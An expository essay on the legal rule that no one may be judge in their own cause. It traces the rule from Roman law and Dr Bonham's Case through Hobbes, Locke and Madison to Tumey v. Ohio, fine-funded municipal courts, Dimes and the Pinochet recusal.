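# The rule that no one may be judge in their own cause, and the reasons for it

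## What the rule says and three explanations of it

The rule is that no one may be judge in their own cause. Lawyers often give it in Latin, as *nemo iudex in causa sua*, and call it the nemo iudex rule for short. *Iudex in Propria Causa* (Yale 1974), a history of the rule, retells a story about a mayor of Hereford who broke it, which Sir John Holt, the Chief Justice of the King's Bench in England, recalled in 1698. The town's charter made the mayor the only judge of its court, and he tried his own lawsuit over land he was claiming. He ended up "laid by the heels", or locked up.

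In its narrowest form, the rule stops a person from judging a lawsuit to which they are a named party. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule 2012), which attacks the maxim as a half-truth, traces how lawyers have widened it. They apply it to judges who are not parties but stand to gain or lose money by the result, and then to judges whose relatives or friends do. A wider version covers judges whose only interest is a small share in the power or pay of the judiciary as a whole. The widest version covers judges who may have no interest at all, but whose impartiality an outsider might reasonably question.

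People have also applied the rule outside the courtroom. In 1995 the US Supreme Court invoked it against the Attorney General, who had certified that a federal employee who was being sued had acted within the scope of the job. The certificate would have shielded the employee from the suit. Vermeule finds this use of the rule strained, since the Attorney General was at most favouring another federal employee.

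A few legal terms come up in nearly every case. Recusal means that a judge steps aside, by choice or because the law requires it. Disqualification means that the law bars a judge from sitting, whether or not the judge agrees. Actual bias is partiality that influenced the judge's decision, or would influence it. Apparent bias, which Australian courts call apprehended bias, exists when the circumstances would lead a reasonable outsider to think the judge might be partial, whether or not the judge is.

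Litigants seldom try to prove actual bias, because they would need clear evidence that the judge's mind was closed. *The Rule Against Bias* (Groves, 2009) explains that English law does not let them question a judge about outside influences on the decision. Courts are also reluctant to make a finding so personal to the judge. Since apparent bias is enough to overturn a decision, hardly anyone has a reason to prove actual bias. Law reports therefore rarely show whether a judge was partial, let alone why. Anyone who wants to know the rule's purpose has to look mainly at which arrangements the courts forbid and which they allow.

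### From Roman law to Dr Bonham's Case

The classic Roman text is an imperial decree of AD 376, preserved as section 3.5.1 of Justinian's Code, a sixth-century collection of the emperors' laws. It bars people from acting as their own judges, on the ground that it is quite unfair to let anyone pass sentence in their own affair. Vermeule cites an editor's note that the older Theodosian Code seems to have drawn this principle from a ban on testifying for oneself. If so, the rule began as a point about unreliable evidence, and treated people who judged their own case as a kind of witness who should not be believed.

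Another law in Justinian's Code, from 530, has a different purpose. It lets litigants reject a judge they suspect, provided they do so before the case begins (*The Enactments of Justinian*, translated by Scott, 1932). The emperor said he wanted lawsuits to proceed "without any suspicion of unfairness". Litigants did not have to prove their suspicions.

The English rule may owe less to Rome than its Latin wording suggests. Bracton, the main English legal treatise of the thirteenth century, has a passage on the subject that closely parallels one in a handbook by Tancred, a specialist in canon law (the law of the Church). Yale still accepts the earlier scholar S. A. de Smith's conclusion that the English common-law judges probably arrived at the rule on their own. They were certainly slower to apply the rule to family ties. As Lord Chancellor in the sixteenth century, Sir Thomas More heard a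 case in which one of his sons-in-law was a party. More ruled against him, and More's biographer told the story as proof of More's integrity.

Medieval practice was uneven even where the judge's own interests were at stake. Abbots and other great landholders had royal grants that let them try cases in their own courts, and some claimed the right to try cases in which they were being sued. In 1293 a litigant objected that a lord who did this would be both party and judge, "which cannot be". The answer was that the court, not the lord, was the judge. In 1457 Chief Justice Prisot reasoned that the law presumes such a lord to be impartial, and that the royal judges could take the case back if the presumption proved wrong. By then, however, judges generally let a lord's court hear the lord's own case only if the grant expressly allowed it.

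The leading precedent for the rule is Dr Bonham's Case of 1610. Henry VIII had given a charter to a college of physicians in London, and Parliament had confirmed it. One clause barred anyone from practising medicine in or near the city without the college's permission, with a penalty of £5 for each month of practice. The next clause allowed four officers of the college, the censors, to fine and imprison physicians for practising badly. Thomas Bonham, a doctor with a Cambridge degree, practised in London without permission. The censors examined him, found him incompetent, fined him £5 and ordered him to stop. Bonham told them that they had no authority over Cambridge doctors and that he would keep practising. They imprisoned him for seven days, and he sued them for false imprisonment and won.

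In *Dr. Bonham's Case*, Sir Edward Coke, the Chief Justice of the Common Pleas, rested the judgment mainly on the wording of the charter. The censors could imprison people for practising badly, whereas Bonham's offence, if he had committed one, was practising without a licence. Coke gave five reasons for keeping the clauses on these two offences apart, and the maxim appears in the fourth. The censors could not be "Judges, Ministers, and parties". They were judges because they passed sentence, ministers because they issued the summons, and parties because they were to have half of the forfeited money. The share of the money gave them a reason to convict. Coke also objected to their issuing the summons, although they earned nothing by it. A person who has decided to summon a man may already have half made up their mind about him.

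The case became famous for Coke's further remark that the common law will control a statute and treat it as void if the statute is "against common right and reason", repugnant (at odds with itself), or impossible to carry out. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether he was claiming a power to override Parliament.

Orth argues in *Did Sir Edward Coke Mean What He Said?* (1999) that Coke meant his words literally. Royal judges would hardly have used the word "void" lightly about a statute that both houses and the king had approved. Coke's successor, Sir Henry Hobart, wrote in 1615 that an Act making a man judge in his own case was void in itself, and in 1701 Holt called Coke's remark "very reasonable and true". Yale adds that Coke's manuscript has been found and proves that his wording was no milder than the printed version.

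The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone took the opposite view. He thought that if a statute let a man try all cases arising in his manor, a court should read it as excluding the man's own cases. But if Parliament explicitly let him try those too, no court could stop it. Orth replies that Blackstone's view describes England after the civil war and the revolution of 1688 had made Parliament supreme, and is a poor guide to what Coke meant in 1610.

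Most of the recent work goes against the reading on which Coke claimed to strike down statutes, though the scholars get there by different routes:

- Helmholz (2009), in *Bonham's Case, Judicial Review, and the Law of Nature*, accepts that Coke was relying on natural law, but argues that natural law as lawyers then understood it gave judges no power to invalidate a statute.
- *What really happened in Dr Bonham's case?* (2025) puts the confusion down to a change in the meaning of "void". Judges of Coke's day used the word when a provision was impossible to apply, or when applying it would have had results that Parliament had not foreseen and would probably have found intolerable.
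- Keener (2025), in *Bonham's Case and Judicial Duty*, confines the remark to specific cases of impossibility, and thinks Coke took it from his own account of repugnant Acts in another case.
- Clark (2026), in *The Knowledge of the Law Is Like a Deep Well*, points out that the case turned on a private Act. Lawyers treated private Acts like grants or conveyances, and could call one void as applied to the facts in front of them.

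Clark's reading fits the older law on abbots, under which a grant did not normally make an abbot judge of his own case unless it expressly gave him that power. Coke's own illustration was a lord with a manor court. The strike-down reading now looks weaker for Coke, although it fits Hobart's words rather well. Either way, the dispute is about the power of judges over Parliament. Coke, Hobart, Holt and Blackstone all chose a law making a man judge of his own case as their example of an unreasonable law. In these passages they treat the unreasonableness as too plain to need much argument, and the arguments for the rule come instead from political philosophers.

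### Hobbes, Madison and Locke

Those philosophers' writings contain three explanations of the rule, often mixed together in a single sentence. The motive explanation is that people with a stake in a case will be tempted to favour themselves. The blind-spot explanation is that even honest people misjudge their own case and cannot tell that they are doing it. The legitimacy explanation is that nobody can expect the losing side, or the public, to accept an interested party's verdict, even if it is accurate.

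In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes asks how people with no government over them could stop fighting. Part of his answer is that they must submit their disputes to an arbitrator. His first reason why no one is a fit arbitrator in their own cause is that we presume everyone acts for their own benefit. The argument needs only this presumption, so Hobbes does not have to show that any particular person would cheat.

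Hobbes then supposes that the person is perfectly fit to judge. Equity gives each party equal benefit, so if one of them may be the judge, the other may be too, and two opposed judges would leave the quarrel unsettled. This equality argument doesn't fit neatly into any of the three explanations. It grants that the self-judge is honest and has good judgment, so it doesn't depend on temptation or blind spots. It is closer to the legitimacy explanation, because it ends with an unsettled quarrel. But its basis is the inequality of letting only one party judge, which would remain even if the loser accepted the result.

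The equality argument also hardly applies to an outsider who merely hopes that one side will win, since there is no rival judge to admit. Hobbes treats this case separately. He says that an arbitrator who will plainly get more "profit, or honour, or pleasure" from one side's victory has taken a bribe, though an unavoidable one, and "no man can be obliged to trust him". The word "bribe" fits the motive explanation, but "unavoidable" implies that the arbitrator may have done nothing wrong. Hobbes's conclusion is about the parties, who have no duty to rely on such a person and so no reason to give up the fight. His is the earliest clear statement of the legitimacy explanation among these writers. Groves finds something close to it in modern law, where judges have increasingly tied the rule to public confidence since Lord Hewart's dictum that justice must be seen to be done.

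In *The Federalist 10*, a 1787 newspaper essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, James Madison distinguishes two effects that Hobbes had not separated. A man's interest in his own cause "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". Madison treats bias as certain and corruption as fairly likely. The motive explanation warns of corruption, but bias can also affect a judge whose integrity is intact. Earlier in the essay, Madison explains that as long as people's reason is connected to their self-love, their opinions and passions will influence each other. He does not claim that people cannot notice this influence. The blind-spot explanation needs that further claim, because a judge who could notice the bias could try to correct for it.

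Madison was mainly concerned with legislatures. When lawmakers vote on private debts, creditors and debtors are deciding their own case, and no outsider is available to decide it instead. He therefore favored a republic so large and varied that a single interest would struggle to form a majority.

Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1690), considers the rule as an objection to his own theory that, where there is no government, everyone has the right to punish breaches of natural law. He expected critics to reply that this makes people judges in their own cases, that self-love will make them partial to themselves and their friends, and that passion and revenge will lead them to punish others too harshly. He "easily" grants that these are serious drawbacks and that government is the proper remedy. As an example, he says that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will scarcely be just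 enough to condemn himself for it. That man's problem is his motive, but the vengeful victim's is harder to classify, since someone in a rage can sincerely believe that a savage punishment is deserved. Locke's term "self-love" covers both cases, and he does not distinguish them.

He then turns the objection on the people most likely to raise it, because absolute monarchs "are but men" and judge their own cases with nobody able to question the result. A person who judges badly where there is no government at least has to answer to the rest of mankind. By Coke's own account, which Orth relates, he told King James something similar in person in 1607, warning that even a monarch was unfit to judge a case between himself and a subject.

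### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations condemn the mayor of Hereford. They part company over what would have put things right.

If the rule exists because a stake in the case gives a judge a motive to favour himself, then the mayor could hear the case if he signed away his claim to the land beforehand. Measures that only weaken the motive should also help, such as a heavy penalty for judges who favour themselves or, for Coke's censors, a fixed fee in place of a share of the money. A trivial stake should not disqualify a judge, because a few pence would not tempt anyone.

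If the problem is blind spots, the mayor has signed too late. He has spent years believing that the land is his, and he will read the deeds with that belief in mind. Neither an oath nor an honest effort to be fair will help, since he cannot see the bias he would have to correct, so someone else must judge the case. By the same reasoning, a judge who never had money at stake should sometimes have to step aside, for instance after taking a firm view of the same dispute in an earlier role. Such cases best distinguish the two explanations, because where a current financial interest is the cause, as in Madison's sentence, removing it early enough might correct the judge's judgment as well as his motive.

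If the mayor awards himself the land and a deed found years later proves him right, then neither temptation nor a blind spot led to a wrong result. If the problem is legitimacy, the judgment was still bad, because the other claimant had no reason to accept it at the time. By the same reasoning, even an impartial judge should step aside if a sensible outsider would suspect him of bias.

Consent offers another test of the three explanations. If the other claimant knows everything and agrees to let the mayor sit, most of the legitimacy complaint disappears, but the temptation and the blind spot are unchanged. Courts give weight to consent. In 1594 the King's Bench let a judgment stand although the plaintiff had become mayor during the suit, because the defendant had not objected in time. Waiver by the parties is still an exception to the bias rule in Australia, according to the Australian Law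 Reform Commission's *The Law on Judicial Bias* (2020). This somewhat supports the legitimacy explanation, but making people object early also prevents delay. Justinian's law of 530 set its deadline for rejecting a judge so that litigants could not drag out their cases for ever.

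## A judge paid only for convictions: Tumey v. Ohio

Three centuries after Coke objected to censors who kept half of the forfeited money, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). The case arose during Prohibition in North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people. The mayor, Pugh, issued a warrant for Tumey's arrest on a charge of possessing liquor in another village. Tumey objected that the mayor had an interest in convicting him. Pugh overruled the objection, tried the case without a jury, convicted Tumey, fined him $100 and ordered him imprisoned until he paid the fine and costs. Prisoners earned a credit of 60 cents a day, so a man with no money would have needed more than five months to work off the fine alone.

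An Ohio law of 1920 let the mayor of any village try liquor offences committed anywhere in the county. In Hamilton County, which includes Cincinnati, this meant an area with more than half a million people. The state's lawyers explained that some cities were failing to enforce Prohibition, and that a share of the fines would encourage the villages to step in. Defendants could appeal, but the higher court would not weigh the evidence afresh. It would overturn a verdict on the facts only if the evidence contradicted the verdict so clearly that it suggested a mistake, bias or wilful disregard of duty.

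### Where the money went

Half of each fine went to the state and half to the village. The village council put half of the village's share into a "secret service fund", which paid 15% of the fine to the detectives and deputy marshals who gathered the evidence and 10% to the prosecuting lawyer. The mayor received a regular salary, plus his costs in liquor cases. Only convicted defendants paid those costs, so he earned nothing extra from an acquittal.

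Between 11 May and 31 December 1923 the court collected more than $20,000 in fines. The payments for that period, with the mayor's costs added, were:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| State of Ohio | $8,992.50 |
| Village, for general use | $4,471.25 |
| Village safety fund | $2,697.25 |
| Deputy marshals, detectives and other employees | $2,697.75 |
| Prosecuting lawyer | $1,796.50 |
| Transporting prisoners, serving writs and similar services | $438.50 |
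| Mayor, in fees and costs | $696.35 |

Pugh made $12 from Tumey's conviction and about $100 a month from all the liquor cases. The village received far more from them than he did. Even so, a majority of its voters signed a petition against the arrangement. Pugh answered that he would continue the "Liquor Court" if the village needed the money and end it otherwise. He also owned a house in the village, and the village spent some of the fines on improvements and repairs.

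### Two grounds and one test

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for the Court, found two separate breaches of this requirement. Pugh had a direct personal interest in the $12. As the village's chief executive, he was also responsible for its finances, which gave him an official reason to convict people and fine them heavily.

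The mayor received the same $12 in costs whatever the fine, so that money gave him a reason to convict but not to be harsh. The village's share grew with the fine, which gave him a reason to be harsh as well. Ohio's lawyers pointed out that Tumey had received the minimum fine and that the evidence clearly showed his guilt. The minimum fine partly answers the concern about village finances, but not the concern about the $12. Taft rejected both points. However strong the evidence, Tumey had a right to an impartial judge, and he had asked for one in time.

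Taft's test has guided American courts ever since. A procedure denies due process if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to convict without enough proof or otherwise favour the state over the defendant. Tumey therefore did not have to prove that Pugh had given in to the temptation, or even that he was the sort of person who might. Taft accepted that there were doubtless mayors whom $12 would not sway. The test depends on how much the judge stood to gain and on what condition, which a court can learn from the statutes and the village accounts.

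The state had a respectable argument. Seven states, including Ohio, still paid some minor judges only when they convicted, and courts in Texas and Georgia had upheld the practice. A Maryland court had refused to assume that justices of the peace would break their oaths for a fee. The challenge in that case came from a justice complaining about a pay cut, and Taft gave the decision little weight. He also looked for an English precedent and found none. A statute of 1388 had paid justices four shillings a day out of a fund of fines, but they received it whether or not they convicted.

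### How small or remote an interest must be

Taft left an exception for costs so small that a court could properly ignore them. English judges had been stricter. In the eighteenth century they quashed an order sending a pauper out of a parish because one of the two justices who made it lived there and paid the local poor rate. Many American courts and legislatures found this strictness unworkable. Taft quoted a South Carolina decision about a Charleston judge who, as a citizen, had a share in a $20 fine payable to the city. The court there remarked that working out the value of that share would trouble "a most eminent calculator". The motive explanation predicts the relaxed American approach.

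The harder cases involve judges who take no fee but whose town keeps the fines. The first was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), decided a year after Tumey's case. The mayor of Xenia, a city of about 9,000, had fined Dugan $1,000 for a second liquor offence, and half of such fines went to the city. The mayor's salary came out of the general fund, which the fines helped fill. But he drew the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted, and the other members of the city commission set it. He was one of five commissioners, and a city manager handled the executive work. Taft called the mayor's connection to the city's finances "remote", and the Court upheld the conviction.

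*Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) reached the opposite result. The mayor of Monroeville, also in Ohio, had fined a driver $50 for each of two traffic offences. He took no fees, but he ran the village, and between 1964 and 1968 his court supplied between 37% and 51% of its revenue. When a new law threatened that income, the village hired a management consultant to study the likely loss. The U.S. Supreme Court held that responsibility for the budget could tempt the mayor to convict, just as a fee could. The driver could have a completely new trial in a higher court, but the Court held that this was not enough, because the mayor would still have the same incentive to convict and the driver was entitled to a neutral judge the first time.

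Justice Byron White dissented, joined by Justice William Rehnquist. White argued that the Court could strike down the whole system only by assuming that mayors would disregard their oaths in every case, or at least often enough to justify a blanket rule. He was unwilling to assume either about the officials of Ohio and 16 other states, and would have looked at each case separately. The majority offered no figures on how often mayors convicted people wrongly, and Taft's test did not require any.

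### Bail in New Orleans and fines in Doraville

In *Caliste v. Cantrell* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit extended the test to rulings other than verdicts and to money that does not go to the judge personally. Harry Cantrell, a magistrate in New Orleans, set the terms on which arrested people could be released before trial. In about half of the cases he required a secured money bond. Defendants usually bought one from a commercial company for a fraction of its face value, and 1.8% of the face value went to a fund for the court's expenses. A $5,000 bond like Adrian Caliste's therefore brought the fund $90, and release without a bond brought it nothing.

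Cantrell personally received none of this money. It paid for secretaries, law clerks, court reporters and office supplies, and bond fees covered 20–25% of the fund's spending. Cantrell had one of 13 votes over the fund, which gave him less influence than the mayor of Xenia had over his city's budget. Judge Gregg Costa nevertheless found Cantrell more like the mayor of Monroeville, because he needed the staff to do his job and, as an elected judge, might be voted out if he couldn't do it.

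Cantrell's lawyers argued that the Supreme Court had quietly replaced Taft's "average man" with an "average judge", who is better at resisting temptation. They relied on a 1986 opinion that had shortened the quotation. Costa replied that this "makes a mountain out of an ellipsis". He also cited a 1981 case about Mississippi justices of the peace, whose pay depended on how many cases people filed in their courts, which gave them a reason to please the police officers and creditors who filed them. The Fifth Circuit struck down that system while accepting that many of the justices were "pure in heart".

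Six days before *Caliste*, a different panel of the same court ruled that New Orleans judges could not decide whether defendants were able to pay fines and fees that went into the fund the judges controlled. WWNO's *New State Law Seeks to Fix New Orleans Judges' Conflict of Interest* reported that Louisiana later passed a law intended to remove the conflict.

Courts have not ruled the same way on every city that relies on fines. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Hilda Brucker v. City of Doraville* (2022), four people sued Doraville, Georgia, which drew 11–25% of its general fund from fines and fees. The city had boasted in its newsletter that the court "contributes heavily to the city's bottom line". The top of that range matches the share in New Orleans, but Doraville won. The city's judge had a fixed salary and no say in the budget, did not know how much his court brought in, and had not spoken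 to the mayor or a council member in years.

The judge's ignorance is good evidence on the motive explanation, because a sum he does not know about can hardly tempt him. But his job was less secure than the result suggests. The city had dismissed the court's two other judges to save money, and he knew in general terms about its financial troubles and the job cuts. The judges on appeal accepted that he had an interest in keeping his job but thought it too indirect to matter, largely because he and the city both believed he could be dismissed only for misconduct or a similar cause.

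The same appeals court had been stricter in 2020 with a private company that supervised people on probation. The company received money for every month a person remained on probation, and the court held that this gave it an unconstitutional interest in lengthening sentences.

Some village mayors still act as judges. According to Streetsblog's *This Louisiana Town Runs Largely on Traffic Fines* (2023), a mayor in Louisiana can preside over a court, and fine or jail people, without any legal qualification. In the year to June 2022, the village of Fenton took in about five times as much revenue as the average Louisiana municipality of its size, mainly because of its mayor's court.

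### Whether pay changes rulings

Taft treated the temptation as obvious, but it is hard to test whether judges give in to it, because places that pay judges differently usually differ in other ways too. For example, American cities with their own court raise over $28 per resident in fines and fees, against just under $13 in cities without one, according to *Municipal Reliance on Fine and Fee Revenues*. But a city that wants revenue from fines may set up a court to get it, and the figures don't include individual rulings.

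A historical change in how judges were paid is a better test. Klerman (2007), in *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law*, studied English judges who received a fee for each case as well as a salary. In 1797 fees made up 37% of the income of the chief justices of the King's Bench and the Common Pleas, and between 13% and 19% of the income of most of their colleagues. Plaintiffs could usually choose among three courts, so a judge who wanted more fees had to attract plaintiffs. Much as in Mississippi, this rewarded judges for a reputation for favouring plaintiffs, whereas Pugh gained directly from each conviction.

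A 1799 statute ended fees for all the judges of these courts except the two chief justices. Klerman collected the leading cases on contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) that two modern legal histories and a casebook cite. Plaintiffs won 69% of the 302 cases before the change and 57% of the 203 cases from then until 1872. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction Klerman predicted.

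Other parts of the data fit less well. When the two chief justices lost their fees in 1825, there was no detectable effect, which Klerman attributes to each having only one vote in four. Plaintiffs won 56% of all reported King's Bench cases in 1798 and 40% in 1800, but their share of wins in the Common Pleas rose from 54% to 60%. The small overall fall could easily be due to chance. People settle cases they expect to lose, so the cases that reach judgment may look much the same even after judges change how they decide them.

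The timing is a bigger problem for the theory that fees influenced the law. Plaintiffs won 78% of the leading cases from 1750 to 1774 but only 54% from 1775 to 1798, while judges were still receiving fees. Klerman attributes the drop to nine King's Bench decisions from the early 1790s that only one of the three books cites. Excluding them would raise the later figure to about 66%, but dropping inconvenient cases after seeing the result is risky. Klerman also considers the judges' class sympathies as an explanation, but doubts they could account for a broad shift around 1799. The study makes it plausible that fees influenced the law but doesn't show by how much.

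*Police issue more traffic tickets when cities need revenue* (Mughan and Singla, 2023) uses a stronger design to study a narrower question. Cities in Indiana learn how much property tax they may collect only after they have finished their budgets. Their losses range from almost nothing to 48% of what they had planned for. Since the shortfall comes as a surprise, it is unlikely to reflect what local voters or officials wanted. For each one percent increase in this need for revenue, judges waited three fewer days before suspending the licence of a driver who had not paid a ticket. Police also wrote more tickets, but only in cities that had their own court and could keep much of the money.

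*Fiscal Incentives in Law Enforcement* (2020) compares towns just above and just below a population threshold that determines how much of the revenue from traffic fines the province receives. Below the threshold, where the province gets more, drivers had about 14 fewer days to pay, and 6% of them paid late, compared with 3% above it. This is persuasive evidence about enforcement, but not about judges' verdicts. None of these studies measures whether a judge with money at stake convicts more innocent people, which was Tumey's complaint.

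They also can't separate the motive explanation from the blind-spot explanation, because both would produce the same three-day difference. An Indiana judge who suspends a licence early may be trying to raise money for the city, or may sincerely have come to believe, in a year when everyone at city hall is worried about the budget, that people who ignore their fines should be treated more strictly.

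A judge who earns no fee can still have reasons to favour one side. *Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly, 2016) argues that judges in the Eastern District of Texas bent procedural rules to attract patent plaintiffs. Federal judges there are not paid from litigants' fees. Klerman and Reilly suggest that judges who want more cases may be seeking prestige, benefits for the local area or re-election.

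### Temptation and the honest judge

Tumey's case supports the motive explanation more than the other two. Taft said that family ties and personal bias were generally matters for legislatures, but that a substantial financial interest in convicting the defendant "certainly" violated the Constitution. This ranking would be odd if the worry were blind spots, because a judge can misjudge his brother's case at least as easily as a stranger's case worth $12 to him. The 1986 decision that Cantrell's lawyers relied on made a similar distinction. A judge's hostility to insurance companies did not disqualify him, but his own pending lawsuits against insurers did.

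The Court upheld the conviction in Xenia because the mayor had a fixed salary and only a limited role in the city's finances, even though he was still a local politician trying liquor cases and the city kept half the fines.

Taft's test still covers judges who never think about the money. It asks whether the arrangement might lead an average person to "forget" the burden of proof, and forgetting is usually unintentional. Taft also asked whether a defendant might reasonably fear an unfair trial from a mayor with so strong a motive to help his village. That question is close to the legitimacy explanation, but the motive explanation can account for the test's breadth without the other two. White was right that the rule disqualifies many mayors who would have kept their oaths. But a court cannot tell from the record whether a mayor convicted someone because he wanted his $12 or because he believed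 the witnesses, so it has to rule on how he was paid.

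## Disqualified without suspicion: Lord Cottenham's shares and Lord Hoffmann's charity

English judges had a stricter rule about money than Taft did, and its leading case arose from a dispute over a canal. In 1797 the Grand Junction Canal Company paid £308 10s for just under four acres near Rickmansworth, in Hertfordshire, and ran its canal and towpath across the land. The seller was only a tenant of the local manor. William Dimes bought the manor in 1831 and claimed the land when the registered tenant died four years later. The common-law courts agreed with him. He then blocked the canal with a bar and a large quantity of bricks, according to the report of the House of Lords' *William Dimes v The Proprietors of the Grand Junction Canal* (1852).

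The company turned to the Court of Chancery, which could forbid people to use rights that the common-law courts had given them. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, headed the court and made an order against Dimes in 1838. In 1846 the Vice-Chancellor, a judge below Cottenham, permanently forbade Dimes to obstruct the canal, and in 1848 Cottenham dismissed Dimes's appeal. Dimes then found out that Cottenham owned shares in the company.

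The High Court of Australia gave details of the shareholding in *Ebner v The Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000). Cottenham held 17 shares of his own, 25 with two partners and 50 as an executor, apparently about 0.8% of the company in all. Two other judges who owned shares in the canal stood aside at other stages of the litigation. Dimes went on to sue over 15 barges that had crossed his land. He also blocked the canal again and spent about seven months in jail for it.

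In 1852 the House of Lords, then the highest court in England, set aside Cottenham's orders. Lord Campbell said that nobody could suppose Cottenham had been influenced "in the remotest degree" by his shares. But he wanted the maxim "held sacred", and hoped that setting aside a Lord Chancellor's decree would teach lower tribunals to avoid even the appearance of being influenced by their own interests. The judges who advised the House compared Cottenham to a witness. Under the old law of evidence, a person with such an interest could not testify in a case, so he could not judge it either. A similar comparison may lie behind the Roman rule.

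Dimes gained very little from his victory. The Vice-Chancellor had his own authority to make decrees, so Cottenham's shares did not invalidate the decree of 1846. The Lords considered that decree on its merits and upheld it, so the ban on obstructing the canal remained in force.

### How automatic disqualification works

Later courts treated *Dimes* as the source of automatic disqualification, which means disqualification because of the judge's interest alone. If the judge is a party to the case, or has money or property at stake in it, the court does not consider whether the interest influenced the judge or whether a sensible outsider would have worried that it might. The judge may sit only if the parties know about the interest and agree, or if nobody else can hear the case. A judgment given in breach of the rule is "voidable", meaning it stands until someone challenges it.

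The amount at stake hardly mattered. In 1863 Mr Justice Blackburn said that a shareholder's interest might be worth less than a farthing (a quarter of an old penny) and still count as an interest. The rule had no equivalent of Taft's exception for trivial costs.

Lord Goff, a twentieth-century Law Lord, said that Cottenham had forgotten about his shares. If Goff was right, the shares can hardly have tempted Cottenham, and it is hard to see how they could have distorted his view of the case without his noticing. That leaves the legitimacy explanation, which Campbell's remarks about appearances support. But the motive explanation still has some force, because Dimes could not check what Cottenham remembered, and a rule that excused forgetful judges would also excuse judges who pretended to forget.

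### Lord Hoffmann and Amnesty International

For almost 150 years after *Dimes*, English courts applied automatic disqualification only to judges who were parties to the case or had money or property at stake. In *In re Pinochet* (1999), the House of Lords extended it to a judge who was not a party and had no money or property at stake. Augusto Pinochet, Chile's head of state from 1973 to 1990, was in Britain for medical treatment in October 1998 when police arrested him at the request of Spain, which wanted to try him for crimes including torture and murder. A lower court held that a former head of state was immune from arrest for acts committed in office, and the prosecutors appealed to the House of Lords.

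Amnesty International, the human rights organisation, obtained permission to intervene in the appeal, and its barristers argued against immunity. On 25 November the Lords ruled against Pinochet by three votes to two. Lord Hoffmann agreed with the other two judges in the majority and gave no reasons of his own.

Pinochet's lawyers had heard rumours that Hoffmann's wife was connected with Amnesty. She had worked there in administrative jobs since 1977. On 7 December an anonymous caller told the lawyers that Hoffmann himself was a director of an Amnesty charity. Amnesty's solicitors confirmed in a letter that he had been one of the two directors of Amnesty International Charity Limited since 1990 and that he chaired it. He was unpaid, was not a member of Amnesty, and had played no part in its intervention.

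The letter added that in 1997 Hoffmann had helped organise an appeal to fund a new Amnesty building. Lord Bingham, the Lord Chief Justice, had helped too, and Pinochet's own solicitors had given £1,000. Bingham had since sat on the court that ruled in Pinochet's favour, so supporting Amnesty evidently did not commit a judge to one side.

Pinochet asked the Lords to cancel their ruling but did not allege actual bias. His barrister argued that an outsider might suspect Hoffmann of favouring Amnesty, and the prosecutors replied that there was no real danger he had done so. Five other Law Lords heard the petition, set the ruling aside on 17 December and gave their reasons in January.

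*Bartle and the Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis and Others* (1999) reports the House of Lords' rehearing before seven judges. In March they again ruled that Pinochet could face extradition, though on far fewer charges. As in *Dimes*, the party who had proved that a judge should not have sat still lost on the main point.

### From money to causes

Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading opinion on the petition, divided bias cases into two categories. In the first, the judge is a party to the case or has a financial or property interest in its outcome. That judge is literally judging their own cause and is automatically disqualified. In the second, the judge has no such stake, but their behaviour or connections, such as a friendship with one of the parties, raise a suspicion of partiality. This judge is not strictly judging their own cause, because any favour they showed would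 benefit someone else.

Browne-Wilkinson put Hoffmann in the first category, though a charity director with no money at stake seems to belong in the second. He accepted that earlier cases of automatic disqualification for an interest had all involved money or property, but thought this was because civil lawsuits are usually about money. In Pinochet's case nobody stood to gain financially. Amnesty's interest was in getting Pinochet tried, and one of the aims in its charity's founding document was "to procure the abolition of torture". Browne-Wilkinson reasoned that if a judge may not rule in a way that enriches himself, he also may not rule in a way that promotes a cause that he is involved in together with one of the parties.

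Critics warned that judges would have to withdraw from any case involving a charity they supported. Browne-Wilkinson replied that the facts were exceptional because Amnesty was a party that had joined the case to argue for a particular result, and Hoffmann was a director of a closely allied charity that shared its aims. He said that normally only judges with an active role as trustee or director of such a charity would need to step aside or tell the parties about it.

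Each of the three explanations can account for part of this reasoning. A charity's director may want its cause to win, which is a non-financial motive. He may also sincerely overrate the legal arguments for it, as the blind-spot explanation predicts. But Goff said the result did not depend on whether Hoffmann held any view about Pinochet's extradition, and Lord Nolan said the appearance of impartiality was "just as important as the reality". The judges were mainly protecting confidence in the court, in a case that had drawn pickets to Parliament and reporters from around the world.

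### Whether the charity and Amnesty were the same party

Hoffmann was a director of the charity, but it was Amnesty that had intervened. Amnesty International (1998) described the charity as operating independently of its main company, and said that Hoffmann's work for it was on the public record. On paper there were three bodies:

- Amnesty International itself was an association of national sections, run by an elected international committee.
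- Amnesty International Limited was a company that carried out the work of the London headquarters.
- Amnesty International Charity Limited paid for the part of that work that counted as charitable in English law.

Amnesty created the charity in 1986 because of a tax problem. In 1982 a judge had held that a trust set up by Amnesty was too political to be a charity, although a trust for research into human rights might qualify. The new charity's only members were the people on Amnesty's international committee, who could appoint and dismiss its directors. The charity commissioned work from the company and paid for it afterwards. The charity's annual report for 1993 listed research on Chile as part of its own work, including a report in which Amnesty called for those responsible for human rights violations to face justice.

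Browne-Wilkinson did not treat Hoffmann as Amnesty, or therefore as a party, because Hoffmann had taken no part in running Amnesty and was legally separate from it. But he treated the charity and Amnesty as parts of one movement working towards the same goals, although they were legally separate too. There was "no room for fine distinctions" between them if justice was to be seen to be done. Goff reached the same result by describing the three bodies as one organisation in practical terms.

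The different treatment is defensible. Amnesty's committee controlled the charity completely, and Amnesty shared all of the charity's purposes, whereas Hoffmann had a career and opinions of his own. The two bodies seem to have counted as one because of this control and shared purpose, rather than their names or legal form. The Lords did not have to decide whether either would be enough alone, as with an independent charity that campaigns for the same things.

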